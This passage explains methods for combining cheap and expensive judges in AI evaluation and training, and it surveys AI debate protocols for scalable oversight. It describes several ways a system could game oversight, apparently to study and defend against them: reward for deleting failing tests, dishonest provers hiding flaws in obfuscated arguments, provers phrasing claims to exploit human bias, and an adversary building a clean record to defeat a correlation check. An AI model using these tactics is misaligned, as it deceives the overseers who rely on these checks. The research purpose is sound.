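Some selection rules need far more computation. *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (Herde, Huseljic and colleagues, 2021) describes one that retrains the model with each possible verdict on each candidate, to find the candidate that should reduce future errors most. Choosing one output from 10,000 candidates, with two possible verdicts each, would take 20,000 training runs. The survey also points out that most older methods assume a judge who never errs, never tires and charges the same for every item. In practice, the outputs that are hard for a reward model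 to score may also take people longer to judge.

Selection can also add waiting time, because each round of choices depends on the verdicts from the last. If judges take a day to return their verdicts, collecting 10,000 judgements takes 100 days in 100 rounds, or ten days in ten rounds. A random sample needs only one round, so it could take a single day with enough judges. Larger rounds shorten the wait but make selection less effective. The reward model selects the whole round before it is trained on any of that round's verdicts, so it may pick hundreds of similar outputs when a few would have resolved its uncertainty. In online training, which already collects verdicts in rounds, selection adds only the time needed to score outputs.

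## Combining cheap and expensive judges

A developer often has two judges, such as a language model that scores an output for a fraction of a cent and an expert who takes half an hour. The cheap judge can score every output, but its systematic errors don't average out. The expensive judge is more accurate but can score only a sample. If that sample is random, the developer can use it to estimate the cheap judge's average error and subtract it from the cheap judge's scores.

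### Correcting the cheap judge's average

Suppose a model scores 10,200 code changes, and an expert reviews a random 200 of them. Of the 10,000 changes the expert doesn't see, the model passes 86%. Among the 200, the model passes 16 changes that the expert fails and fails 4 that the expert passes. The expert therefore passes 12 fewer changes than the model, or 6 percentage points fewer. Subtracting this from 86% gives a corrected pass rate of 80%.

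In general, let *G* be the cheap verdict on an output and *H* the expensive one. The estimate is

average of *G* over *N* unreviewed outputs + average of (*H* − *G*) over *n* reviewed ones.

Over many random samples, the first term averages to the cheap judge's true pass rate, and the second to the expensive judge's rate minus the cheap judge's. Adding them cancels the cheap judge's rate, so the estimate is unbiased relative to the expensive judge, however bad the cheap judge is.

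Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues named this approach in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) and extended it to medians, other quantiles and regression coefficients. For averages, it is the difference estimator, an older tool from survey statistics. The method assumes that the cheap judge is independent of the data used for the correction. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) also stresses this condition. If the developer trains the cheap judge on the same 200 reviews, it will agree with the expert unusually often on those changes, and the correction will be too small.

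### When the cheap judge helps

The two terms use separate outputs, so their variances add up to

Var(*G*)/*N* + Var(*H* − *G*)/*n*.

The first term is small because there are many cheap verdicts. In the example, *H* − *G* is −1 for 8% of changes, +1 for 2% and 0 for the rest. The variance of *H* − *G* is 0.10 − 0.06² = 0.096, compared with 0.16 for the expert's verdicts alone. The standard error falls from 2.8 to 2.2 points, as if the expert had reviewed 324 changes instead of 200.

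The cheap judge can also make the estimate worse. Since Var(*H* − *G*) = Var(*H*) + Var(*G*) − 2Cov(*H*, *G*), a cheap judge that guesses has zero covariance with the expert and only adds variance. *PPI++* (2023) solves this by multiplying the cheap verdicts in both terms by a weight λ. The estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes. When cheap verdicts are plentiful, the best λ is Cov(*H*, *G*)/Var(*G*). The variance is then 1 − ρ² times that of the expert-only estimate, where ρ is the correlation between the two judges' verdicts.

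The table shows how many expert reviews alone would be as informative as 200 expert reviews combined with 10,000 cheap verdicts. The expert passes 80% of changes in every case.

| Cheap judge | Agreement with expert | Worth with λ = 1 | Worth with the best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly passes 2% of changes and wrongly fails 1% | 97% | 970 | 1,014 |
| Wrongly passes 8% and wrongly fails 2% | 90% | 324 | 351 |
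| Passes everything | 80% | 200 | 200 |
| Passes a random 80% | 68% | 99 | 200 |

A developer usually has to estimate λ from the same reviews, which adds a small bias that fades as the sample grows.

The same saving applies to comparisons. Detecting an improvement from 80% to 82% took about 6,300 judgements per version. With plentiful cheap verdicts from the second judge in the table, the expert has to supply about 3,500 per version. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for planning such tests and warns that researchers who treat predictions as correct labels will plan samples that are too small.

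*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that the savings from a cheap judge are small when developers test a new system that may be better than the judge, which is where they most want savings. If the cheap judge is no more accurate than the system, no unbiased method can cut the number of expensive judgements by more than half, even with unlimited cheap verdicts.

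Suppose a system and a cheap judge each answer 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and the judge fails the system whenever their answers differ. In the best case, they never make a mistake on the same question. The judge then catches every mistake the system makes, but it makes equally many mistakes itself, so half of its rejections are wrong. The squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the correct ones is 0.375, so adding the cheap judge makes 200 expensive judgements worth at most 320. This factor of 1.6 rises towards two as both accuracies approach 100%.

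In tests on exam questions and chatbot conversations, Dorner and colleagues found savings above a factor of two only when leading models judged much weaker ones. But using the judge's verdicts uncorrected can be worse than giving up the savings. On yes-or-no questions, if several systems know every answer the judge knows, plus some it doesn't, the judge marks each additional right answer as a mistake and ranks the systems in reverse order of accuracy.

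### How often to call the expensive judge

With a fixed budget, the developer has to decide what share of outputs the expensive judge should score. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) looks for the share that minimises the expected squared error of an unbiased estimate within that budget. The cheap judge gives every output a score *G*, and with probability *p* the expensive judge also gives it a score *H*. The method records *G* + (*H* − *G*)/*p* if the expensive judge was called and *G* otherwise. This applies the inverse-probability weighting from the previous section to the correction, *H* − *G*.

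Let *V* be the variance of the expensive verdicts and *M* the average squared difference between the two judges, which for pass-or-fail verdicts is simply their rate of disagreement. Let *c* be the cost of a cheap judgement divided by that of an expensive one. For a given budget, the squared error is proportional to

(*V* − *M* + *M*/*p*)(*p* + *c*).

The first factor is the variance per output, and the second is the cost per output. Multiplying them out leaves two terms that depend on *p*, namely (*V* − *M*)*p* and *cM*/*p*. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, so

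*p* = √(*cM*/(*V* − *M*)).

If *M* is *V*/(1 + *c*) or more, the developer should send everything to the expensive judge and drop the cheap one.

If the cheap judge that disagrees with the expert on 10% of changes costs 1% as much per verdict, the expert should review 13% of changes, and the developer saves 27% compared with using only the expert. If it costs 10% as much, the expert should review 41%, and the saving falls to 3%. The judge that disagrees on only 3% of changes saves the developer 73% when its verdicts cost 1% as much as the expert's.

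Calling the expensive judge at the same rate for every output wastes expert time if the cheap judge is reliable on some outputs and not on others. Under the best rule, the developer calls the expensive judge with a probability proportional to √*u*, where *u* is the cheap judge's expected squared error on that output. If √*u* exceeds a threshold, the developer always calls the expensive judge. They find this threshold by trying a range of values.

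The researchers tested both rules on 1,073 comparisons between the chatbots GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 to estimate how often GPT-4 wins. The cheap judge was a Gemma model with four billion parameters, trained on comparisons between other chatbots. The expensive judge was the majority of ten verdicts by Gemini 1.5 Flash. To reach a typical error of five points, the variable rule needed about 40% of the budget required by the expensive judge alone. On a subset containing only the comparisons where Gemma's confidence was highest or lowest, it needed about 50%.

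These runs took *M*, *V* and the other settings from the comparisons between other chatbots. Gains were smaller when the method had to estimate these settings from 200 initial expensive judgements. The variable rule improved little on the fixed rate on the full set of comparisons, and on a test of whether answers are correct and supported by a document, because the cheap judge's estimated uncertainty hardly varied between outputs. A version given the true errors often did much better, so the main limitation was the estimate of *u*.

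Only the test with documents used humans as the expensive judges. The 40% figure shows how cheaply a developer can estimate Gemini's verdicts, which may differ from people's.

### Splitting a training budget

*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) reports the main experiment on spending a label budget in training. It sets the price of a correct label at $1 and that of a weak label at $0.10. These dollars are a made-up currency, since expert labels on hard tasks may cost far more. Qwen-1.5 0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, supplied the weak labels. Llama-3 8B was trained first on weak labels and then on correct labels for other examples. The tasks were existing language tests, mostly of reading comprehension, common sense and science, turned into yes-or-no questions.

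On average over five tasks, weak labels alone were best for budgets up to $64, a mixture was best at $256 to $512, and correct labels alone were best from $1,024. The formula for bias and variance predicts a similar switch. A budget of *B* dollars buys either *B* correct labels, which give a mean squared error of σ²/*B*, or 10*B* weak labels, which give *b*² + σ²/(10*B*). If the standard deviation σ is 0.5 and the bias *b* is 0.05, the switch from weak to correct labels comes at $90.

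The next table gives the percentage accuracy of five methods, averaged over three tasks. The number in brackets is the percentage of weak labels at which the method worked best.

| Method | $5 | $17 | $65 | $257 | $1,025 | $4,097 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak labels, then correct ones | – | 60 (100) | 70 (100) | 77 (90) | 82 (30) | 87 (0) |
| Same, with two examples in each prompt | – | 63 (100) | 75 (100) | 77 (90) | 84 (30) | 88 (0) |
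| Same, rewarding confident answers | – | 59 (100) | 69 (100) | 76 (90) | 82 (90) | 86 (0) |
| Same, with correct labels for the most uncertain examples | – | 60 (100) | 70 (100) | 79 (90) | 82 (90) | 87 (0) |
| Examples in the prompt, no training | 58 (100) | 58 (100) | 58 (100) | 58 (100) | 58 (100) | 58 (100) |

The shares are percentages of the number of labels, not of the money spent. With a budget of $257, a 90% share means about 1,200 weak labels and 135 correct ones, and the two groups cost roughly the same. With $1,025, a 30% share of weak labels uses about 4% of the budget, so the first method's result is close to the five-task average.

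Choosing the most uncertain examples for correct labelling raised accuracy from 77% to 79% with a $257 budget and made no difference at other budgets. With three runs and standard deviations of one to two points, that gain could be due to chance. Putting two weakly labelled examples in each prompt raised accuracy more, by up to five points. When a larger, four-billion-parameter Qwen model supplied the weak labels, the advantage of mixing shrank because weak labels alone did better.

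The budget doesn't include the 8,000 correct labels used to train the small model on each task. At $1 each, those labels would cost almost twice the largest budget in the table. The results therefore apply when a cheap judge already exists, and a developer who has to build one would need to add its cost.

Mallen and Belrose also tested larger models on MMLU, a set of exam questions, with weak labels that were 70% accurate. Neither 256 nor 1,024 correct labels reliably brought out what Llama-3 8B knew, but the same amounts brought out most of what Llama-3 70B knew. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% accuracy with ten examples, the minimum for OpenAI's training service, so the test couldn't show whether weak labels would help it at smaller budgets. These results give some support to Shlegeris's suggestion that developers of large models should buy fewer and better judgements, but GPT-4o-mini had also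 received other training that could explain its result.

In the cost-aware method, the best share of expensive judgements is the same for every budget, because the correction removes the cheap judge's bias. But training on weak labels first and correct labels later doesn't measure or subtract the weak labels' errors, so they lose their value as the budget grows.

The models and tasks are also far from current practice. The systems probably knew most of the answers from earlier training, and nobody tested human labellers or long tasks by agents. The same trade-off applies to human raters. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science*, another part of the institute's research agenda, lists as an open question whether giving raters more time per judgement helps if they then make fewer judgements.

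### Correcting a training signal

Correcting the average verdict does not improve training. If 5% of outputs are deleted tests, the judge who passes 70% of attempted fixes and every deleted test has a pass rate five points too high. Subtracting five points from every verdict corrects the pass rate but leaves deletions 30 points ahead of attempted fixes, so training still favours deletions.

The developer has to correct the gradient instead. The same formula works because the gradient is also an average over outputs. The developer computes the gradient from cheap verdicts on all outputs, then adds the average difference between the expensive and cheap gradients on the reviewed ones. In the example, every difference comes from a deletion, so the correction removes the reward for deletions without changing the reward for attempted fixes.

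Correcting the cheap judge's judgements using a small sample reviewed by the expensive judge removes the bias between the two, along with the part of the error floor caused by that bias. However, the correction is only as precise as the small sample allows. If training uses the same reviews at every update, their sampling error acts like a fixed bias. The reviewed outputs also become outdated as the system changes.

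*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applies the correction to DPO. The corrected loss is the usual loss on many AI-labelled comparisons, minus the average difference between the loss with the AI label and the loss with the human label on a smaller set that has both. If a different model wrote the responses in the smaller set, the method reweights that set's comparisons by how likely their responses would be in the larger one.

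The method's shortfall in reward is at most of order √(*d*/*N*) + √(*dν*/*n*), plus a term for errors in the reweighting. Here *d* measures how complex the possible policies are, *N* is the number of AI labels, *n* is the number of human labels, and *ν* is the rate at which the two kinds disagree. The number of human labels needed for a given bound is therefore proportional to *ν*.

In the main experiments, the researchers flipped a random 40% of the correct labels to imitate an AI judge and restored the correct label on 20% of comparisons. A further test used a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters as the cheap judge and one with 30 billion as the expensive judge. The two agreed on 62% of comparisons. The table shows the percentage of contests the trained model won.

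| Task | Mixed labels, no correction | Mixed labels, corrected | All labels correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 83.9 | 93.3 | 96.1 |
| Summaries | 65.0 | 78.8 | 80.4 |
| Dialogue | 55.3 | 67.1 | 68.0 |
| Dialogue, with the small Qwen model as cheap judge | 72.3 | 79.1 | 83.7 |

These gains are large, but they don't show that the AI labels were useful, because Xia and colleagues didn't compare their method with training on the human labels alone. Random flips are also noise rather than systematic error, so only the last row tests the correction on a judge with its own biases.

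Without a tuned λ, a cheap judge with a 40% flip rate would make an estimate of an average near 50% worse, because the differences between the two judges have a variance of about 0.40, while the expensive verdicts have a variance of only 0.25. Training may behave differently, but a result from their second method also suggests that weighting matters. On summaries, that method won 71.7% of contests, compared with 66.2% without correction, and giving the human labels additional weight raised its win rate to 77.6%.

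*DeDPO* (2026) uses the same idea to train image generators and reports results that match or exceed those from fully human-labelled data. The correction is designed only to reproduce training on human labels, so any improvement beyond that must come from something else, such as chance or a larger dataset.

### Sending uncertain pairs to a better judge

Another option is to replace the cheap judge's verdict with the expensive judge's when the cheap judge is uncertain. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) does this during online RLHF. The cheap judge is a reward model that compares two responses and estimates its own uncertainty. If the uncertainty is above a threshold, a large language model reasons about the pair and gives the verdict. Each response's training reward is its average advantage over the other responses to the same prompt,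 so verdicts from both judges can be used in the same calculation.

The judges can differ widely in accuracy. On the hard part of RM-Bench, a test in which style can mislead a judge, a leading reward model was right 46.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was right 78.9% of the time.

The method tries to separate two kinds of uncertainty. A pair may be unlike anything in the reward model's training data, or it may be so close that people disagree about it. A better judge can help with an unfamiliar pair but helps little with a close one, so only unfamiliarity counts towards the threshold for sending a pair to that judge. On reward-model benchmarks and in the trained systems, choosing pairs this way beat choosing the same number at random.

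Suppose a reward model is confident about 80% of pairs and right on 90% of those, but uncertain about the rest and right on only 60% of them. Suppose a better judge is right on 85% of the pairs in each group. The reward model alone is right on 84% of all pairs. Sending a random fifth of the pairs to the better judge barely changes this, but sending the uncertain fifth raises accuracy to 89%, which is more than the better judge would achieve alone.

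Eight of the remaining 11 points of error come from pairs that the reward model gets wrong with high confidence. The better judge receives none of these pairs unless the developer also sends it a random share of the confident ones.

### Weighting by stated confidence

Judges can also say how sure they are. *Cognitive Science* notes that weighting answers by confidence makes combined estimates more precise, and asks whether it would also improve training. A developer could give less weight to choices a rater is unsure about, or to raters whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. UK AISI lists both as open questions.

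Some datasets, such as MultiPref (used in *ResponseRank*), already record how strongly each annotator preferred the chosen response. This is similar to confidence but not the same, since a judge can be certain that one response is only slightly better.

Under the flip-rate rule, a judgement that is right with probability *a* carries a signal of 2*a* − 1, so its best weight in an average is proportional to 2*a* − 1. Suppose a developer has 100 judgements on outputs of which about half are good. If fifty judgements are right 95% of the time and fifty are right 60%, the best weights are 0.9 and 0.2.

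| Weights | Worth in error-free judgements |
|---|---|
| All equal | 30 |
| Match each judgement's accuracy | 43 |
| Same two weights, assigned at random | 22 |
| Same two weights, assigned the wrong way round | 8 |

Good confidence reports therefore add about 40% to the value of the judgements. Uninformative reports reduce that value, and if the less accurate judges are the more confident ones, the developer loses three quarters of it. Overconfidence does no harm if it raises all the weights by the same factor, because only their ratios matter.

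The table assumes that judges' errors are random. If a reviewer is certain that deleting a failing test is fine, weighting judgements by confidence increases the reward for deletions. Weighting can distort a pass rate even when the confidence is accurate, because judges are surer about easy outputs, which then count for too much.

Inaccurate confidence matters less in the correction method, where the developer can use the cheap judge's stated probability as its score and remove the average error using the random sample of expensive verdicts. The inaccuracy then makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. The developer can also use the same sample to check how often judges who claim to be 90% sure agree with the expert.

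### When the expensive judge is wrong

All these corrections treat the expensive verdict as correct. If the expert's pass rate for changes is five percentage points too high, the corrected rate will be too, and the cheap verdicts will only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

The correction can remove information. Suppose 3% of code changes contain a subtle vulnerability that the expert misses, while the cheap judge, a program that searches for known patterns, finds them all. The method treats each finding as a mistake by the cheap judge and raises the estimated pass rate by three percentage points to cancel them. Training on the corrected signal would teach the system that such code is acceptable.

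The developer chooses which judge to treat as the better one. Xia and colleagues used the small Qwen model as the biased judge in one experiment and as the stand-in for people in others. They used the larger Qwen model as the expensive judge in one test and the cheap one in another. The mathematics is the same in each case, and training moves towards whichever judge the developer labels expensive.

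UK AISI lists limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots as sources of systematic error in human experts' judgements. It considers a setting where the AI system knows more about the task than its judges do.

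## Debate protocols that need few judgements

The methods so far select which outputs an expensive judge reviews, but the judge still has to assess each one in full, which can take days for a long contract or a large code change. AI debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, is meant to shorten the review itself. One AI system, the proposer, defends an output, and another, the opponent, looks for a fault in it. The judge rules only on the fault the opponent points to.

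Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a debate about a large code change. The opponent claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The proposer traces the function step by step, the opponent disputes a call to a library, and the proposer cites the library's documentation. The opponent replies that the production system runs a different version. A judge can quickly check which version it runs without understanding the rest of the change.

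### One flaw in 10,000 steps

Suppose an argument has 10,000 steps, its conclusion depends on all of them, and exactly one is wrong. A judge who checks *n* random steps finds the flaw with probability *n*/10,000.

| Method | Steps judged | Chance of finding the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 100 | 1% |
| Random sample | 1,000 | 10% |
| Random sample | 9,500 | 95% |
| Opponent points to the flaw | 1 | 100% |

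The last row assumes that the opponent finds the flaw and that the judge recognises it. If that assumption holds, the judge can also trust an argument to which the opponent has no valid objection. The opponent still has to read all 10,000 steps, so debate moves most of the work from the judge to a machine.

The advantage is this large only because the flaw is so rare. If 5% of the steps were wrong, a random sample of 59 would include at least one wrong step 95% of the time.

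Asking judges about a single disputed step also reduces the effect of their noise. If each person's verdict is flipped 20% of the time, a majority of 11 people is wrong about that step only 1.2% of the time. A judge who checked every step and wrongly rejected 1% of the correct ones would raise about 100 false alarms over 10,000 correct steps.

### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves when such a protocol gives the right answer. "Doubly-efficient" means that the judge needs little time and an honest debater needs not much more time than solving the problem takes. The 2018 analysis assumed that debaters had unlimited computing power.

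They treat a task as a computation of *T* steps, some of which require a human judgement. In their example, a review of research on caffeine and learning must leave out studies with clear methodological flaws, so someone has to judge each study.

In the simplest version, people always give the same answer to the same question. The proposer writes out all *T* steps, the opponent names one, and the judge checks it against the earlier steps it relies on. In another version, the proposer gives the state of the computation at the halfway point and the opponent picks the half that contains the error. The debaters repeat this until one step remains, which takes 14 rounds for 10,000 steps. In both versions, the number of human judgements doesn't grow with *T*. The debaters predict human answers from what they have already learned, so only the judge's questions go to people.

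In reality, people's answers vary, so the main theorem assumes each question has a fixed probability of being answered yes. Tiny errors in these probabilities can add up. Suppose the final answer is yes only if 10,000 separate answers are all yes, and each of those is certain to be. The final answer is then certain to be yes, but if the proposer understates each probability by 0.0001, its probability falls to 37%, even though no single step looks wrong.

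The Lipschitz constant *K* measures this sensitivity. If each question's probability changes by at most δ, the probability of a final yes changes by at most *K*δ. The table gives approximate values of *K* for four ways to combine 10,000 answers.

| Rule for the final answer | *K* | *K*² |
|---|---|---|
| Use one answer, chosen at random | 1 | 1 |
| Majority vote, each answer yes with probability 70% | 4.7 | 22 |
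| Majority vote, each answer yes with probability 51% | 55 | 3,000 |
| All answers must be yes, each certain | 10,000 | 100 million |

The protocol works as follows.

1. At each step, the proposer states the probability that a person would answer yes.
2. The debaters jointly generate a random number, so that neither controls it, and use it to draw an answer with that probability. The computation continues from this answer.
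3. The opponent can stop the debate at any step by claiming that the stated probability is wrong.
4. The judge then collects many human answers to that one question. If the share of yes answers is too far from the stated probability, the opponent wins. Otherwise the proposer wins.
5. If the opponent never objects, the result of the last step stands.

In the caffeine review, the proposer might leave out a study and state that three in four people would see a clear flaw in it. If the opponent objects, raters look at only that study.

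Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest proposer wins with probability at least 3/5 when its claim is true, and that an honest opponent limits the proposer's chance of winning to 2/5 when the claim is false. Repeating the debate widens this gap. The judge needs on the order of *K*² human answers, however large *T* is. Running the whole computation takes at most about *T* answers, so the protocol saves judgements only if *K* grows more slowly than √*T*. In the table, a clear majority easily meets this condition, but a rule that needs 10,000 yes answers is far from meeting it.

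The constants in the proof are far too large to be practical. The judge collects 192*d*² ln 100 answers, where *d* is 150*K* rounded up. For *K* = 1, this is 192 × 150² × 4.605, or about 20 million answers to a single question. The number is this large because the proof uses generous margins and was not optimised. The computer-checked version uses different constants.

A rough calculation gives a much smaller number. It assumes that *K* is 1, the debaters know people's probabilities exactly, and the judge asks 400 people and accepts a gap of up to 5 percentage points. An honest proposer survives about 95% of challenges, and a proposer that is more than 10 points off loses over 97% of them. Smaller lies can raise a false claim's chance of winning from one third to at most 43%, while a true claim still wins at least 63% of the time. For *K* = 5, the margins have to be five times tighter, so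 the judge needs 25 times as many people, or 10,000 answers, which equals the number of steps in the example.

A developer can sometimes lower *K* by redesigning the task. For example, in a task where all 10,000 steps must succeed, *K* is only about 7 if every step uses the majority answer of 101 people and each person gives the majority's answer with probability 80%. The judge still needs to consult people about only the disputed step.

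### What a judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how many bits a judge must read to decide a debate. They describe the task as a circuit, a fixed network of logic gates that each combine two yes-or-no values into one. The proposer writes down the output of every gate, and the opponent gives the number of a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads that number, the gate's claimed output and its two inputs. This makes

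log₂(number of gates) + 3

bits, which is about 17 for 10,000 gates, 23 for a million and 33 for a billion.

This can't be improved much. If the result depends on all *n* bits of the input, the judge has to read at least log₂ *n* bits. Even a judge who chooses at random what to read, and may be wrong a third of the time, has to read at least log₂ *n* − 3 bits.

Twenty of the 23 bits identify the gate to check, and the other three are used in that single check, so the 23 bits do not represent 23 human judgements. The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who makes no mistakes. If the judge misread each bit with probability 1%, there would be a 21% chance of at least one error among the 23, and an error in the gate's number would lead the judge to check the wrong gate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list debaters with limited computing power and questions about human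 values as open problems.

### The argument for a few judgements

Written as an argument, the claim behind these protocols is as follows.

Premise 1 (checkability): A good output has a step-by-step argument that the overseer would accept after checking every step.

Premise 2 (search): If a step is wrong, the opponent can find it.

Premise 3 (independence): Where the argument combines several pieces of evidence, their errors are independent.

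Premise 4 (accuracy): People's answers about the disputed step are right on average.

Conclusion: A few judgements per debate give the same verdict as a check of the whole argument.

In doubly-efficient debate, the first premise applies literally, because the proposer has to write out the whole argument in a form that people could check. In the code example, the proposer would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. A very capable system may also reach correct answers that no argument of manageable length could justify in terms people can follow.

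### When neither debater can find the flaw

A proposer can avoid writing out the whole argument by splitting a claim into subclaims and expanding only the one that the opponent disputes. In 2020, Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments with people, described a weakness of this approach called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest proposer can split an easy question into subclaims so hard that neither debater can tell which one is false.

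Suppose the question is whether a very large number is prime, and it is really the product of two large primes. Both debaters know from a fast test that it isn't prime. The proposer claims that it is, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and claims for each range that it contains no factor. At least one of these ten claims is false, but finding out which would require factoring the number, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time, so the opponent can only guess. If one of 10,000 final steps is wrong, a guess has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding it, no better than checking one step at random.

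Prover-estimator debate (Brown-Cohen et al., 2025) removes the need to find the flaw. The proposer, here called the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. The opponent, here called the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its estimated probability is too high, too low or about right. The debate continues with that subclaim.

In each round, the prover earns a reward if the estimator's new probabilities contradict its previous probability in the direction the prover predicted, and loses the same amount if they don't. In the last round, a human verdict replaces the new probabilities. Rewards are larger in later rounds, so an honest prover who exposes a contradiction only in a late round can still make up for earlier losses.

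In the example with prime numbers, suppose exactly one of the ten claims is false. The estimator can give each a 90% probability of being true. The prover doesn't know which one is false either, so the claim it picks is probably true, and the estimator is only 10 percentage points off. After another round of this kind, the estimator is about one point off, and the prover has little to gain.

More generally, the estimator can find probabilities that the prover cannot, on average, distinguish from the truth. This takes somewhat more computation than the prover uses. The proof's bound on this computation grows with 2^(2*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims per round. Ten subclaims contribute a factor of about a million, so the protocol suits arguments that split into few parts at a time.

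A correct argument can also lose under this protocol, because an estimator can doubt many subclaims slightly. If ten subclaims must all be true, lowering the probability of each from 100% to 99% lowers the main claim's to about 90%. An honest prover therefore needs a stable argument, in which small errors in the subclaims' probabilities cause even smaller errors in the main claim's. The main theorem requires that changing every subclaim's probability by less than ε changes the main claim's by less than ε/2. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) illustrate stability in *Prover-Estimator Debate* with subclaims that are each 90% likely and together make the main claim 95% likely.

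These protocols need stability to be useful, because an honest prover may lose without it. They don't need it to be safe, because a dishonest prover earns little on average even without it.

Barnes praised the technical work but doubted that it should change many minds about obfuscated arguments. In her view, the protocol doesn't solve her original examples, and it excludes any argument in which errors accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step. Irving agreed that the result shouldn't change views substantially. Stability rules out arguments like the 10,000-step one with a single flaw, even after the flaw is repaired.

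Using one verdict per debate also saves fewer judgements than it might seem to. The theorem guarantees a gap of order 1/*n* between the rewards for honesty and for lying, where *n* is the length of the question, so training may need about *n* debates to get a useful signal. That is still far fewer than simple recursive debate may need, which can be a higher power of *n*. The guarantee covers most questions but not all, so it suits only settings that can tolerate some errors.

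### Stable arguments and random checks

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler rule for the same class of problems. The opponent either wins the debate by showing that the proposer's argument is too sensitive to small errors, or picks a subclaim to debate next. The guarantee holds for each question rather than on average, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the other debater does.

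In one example, a claim counts as true if most of 99 papers support it. Suppose the proposer says that 66 do. If the main claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so the proposer is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. An opponent who picks one of the 66 at random therefore has at least a 17 in 66 chance (about 26%) of finding an error. If the proposer says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single error could change the result, and the chance of finding it may be as low as 1 in 50. Under the protocol, the opponent may reject such an argument as too sensitive to error.

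Suppose each of the 99 claims rests on 99 further claims in the same way. This gives 9,801 final claims, close to the 10,000 steps of the earlier example. A debate ends at a false claim at least 6.6% of the time, so 44 debates, with one human judgement each, catch a lie with 95% probability.

But random checks of the final claims would do almost as well here. At least 17 in 99 claims at the first level are false, and so are at least 17 in 99 of the claims under each false one, so at least 2.9% of all final claims are false. About 100 random checks would have a 95% chance of including a false claim. An opponent saves thousands of judgements when there is only one flaw and it can find it. When it cannot find the flaw, the protocol relies on errors being common, and random checks can then work almost as well.

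*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) replaces the opponent with random checks of the human answers. If a result stays the same when up to a fraction ε of those answers are wrong, then a false result requires more than that fraction to be wrong, and on the order of 1/ε checks are enough to find an error. For ε = 1%, 299 random checks find one with 95% probability. The protocol also has to stop the prover from changing its answers once it knows which ones the judge will check, so some versions make the prover commit to them in advance.

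Chen and colleagues prefer a single prover because debate assumes two systems of equal ability, the right incentives, and at least one truthful debater. Irving accepts the point about ability in the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. He expects that a much stronger prover could make arguments that its opponent can't counter, so he suggests using similar models and giving the opponent access to the prover's context or thoughts.

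Further savings will need stronger assumptions about human judgement. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better than theirs if it relies only on people's answers to questions, with no assumptions about how those answers are related.

### When the evidence shares a weakness

A developer can make an argument stable by collecting many pieces of evidence for each human judgement and taking a majority vote. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this works if the evidence is independent, but they warn that a developer cannot verify independence with any number of questions to the judge. If a developer uses this method, safety also depends on independence, because correlated evidence could make a false claim look well supported.

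*Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction* (2026) shows how badly the construction can fail when pieces of evidence share errors. Suppose each piece is wrong 10% of the time. With 101 independent pieces, the majority is almost never wrong. If all 101 rely on one assumption that fails 10% of the time, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and adding more pieces that rely on it doesn't help. Checking single pieces wouldn't distinguish the two cases, because the error rate is 10% in both.

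Even a correlation of 0.01 makes any amount of evidence worth at most 100 independent pieces, by the same formula as for correlated judges. With a 10% error rate, a majority vote over a very large number of pieces then fails at most about 0.6% of the time, by Cantelli's inequality. This rate is low for one judgement but dangerous for an argument that needs thousands of them.

The note proposes estimating the correlation from past debates with the same prover and distrusting the vote if this bound is too high, but a patient adversary could build up a clean record first. The note also stresses that the original theorem is correct under its assumptions, that Brown-Cohen and colleagues had already named the problem, and that no debate specialist has checked the note. The example with the shared assumption follows directly from the definition, so it doesn't depend on such a check.

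### When people are wrong on average

Doubly-efficient debate can handle human answers that vary randomly, but asking more people about the disputed step doesn't remove systematic error. Training may also reward debaters for steering the debate towards questions that people get wrong.

Charlie Steiner responded to Brown-Cohen and Irving that if people find positive-sounding claims more probable, a prover could phrase its subclaims to exploit this bias. Irving replied that debate is a faster way to evaluate a large computation that uses human judgements. If systematic errors in those judgements make the full computation unsafe, evaluating it faster doesn't make it safe.

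In 2025, Irving also proposed a rule for cases where people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but nobody knows which. Before the debate, the opponent chooses a classifier that marks at most a fraction ε of questions as unreliable. Whenever the debate reaches a marked question, the opponent may replace the human answer with any other answer. When both debaters have unlimited computing power, the proposer wins only if it has an argument that holds for any such set of errors.

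Storing a full list of marked questions would be impossible, so Irving suggests freezing a copy of the opponent. The protocol asks this copy whether it rejects a question and resets it each time to keep its answers consistent. Testing the copy on random questions then shows whether it rejects too many. This test needs no human judgement, and with 10,000 draws the standard error of a 1% rejection rate is 0.1 percentage points. However, the frozen copy has to predict which questions will matter, which is difficult.

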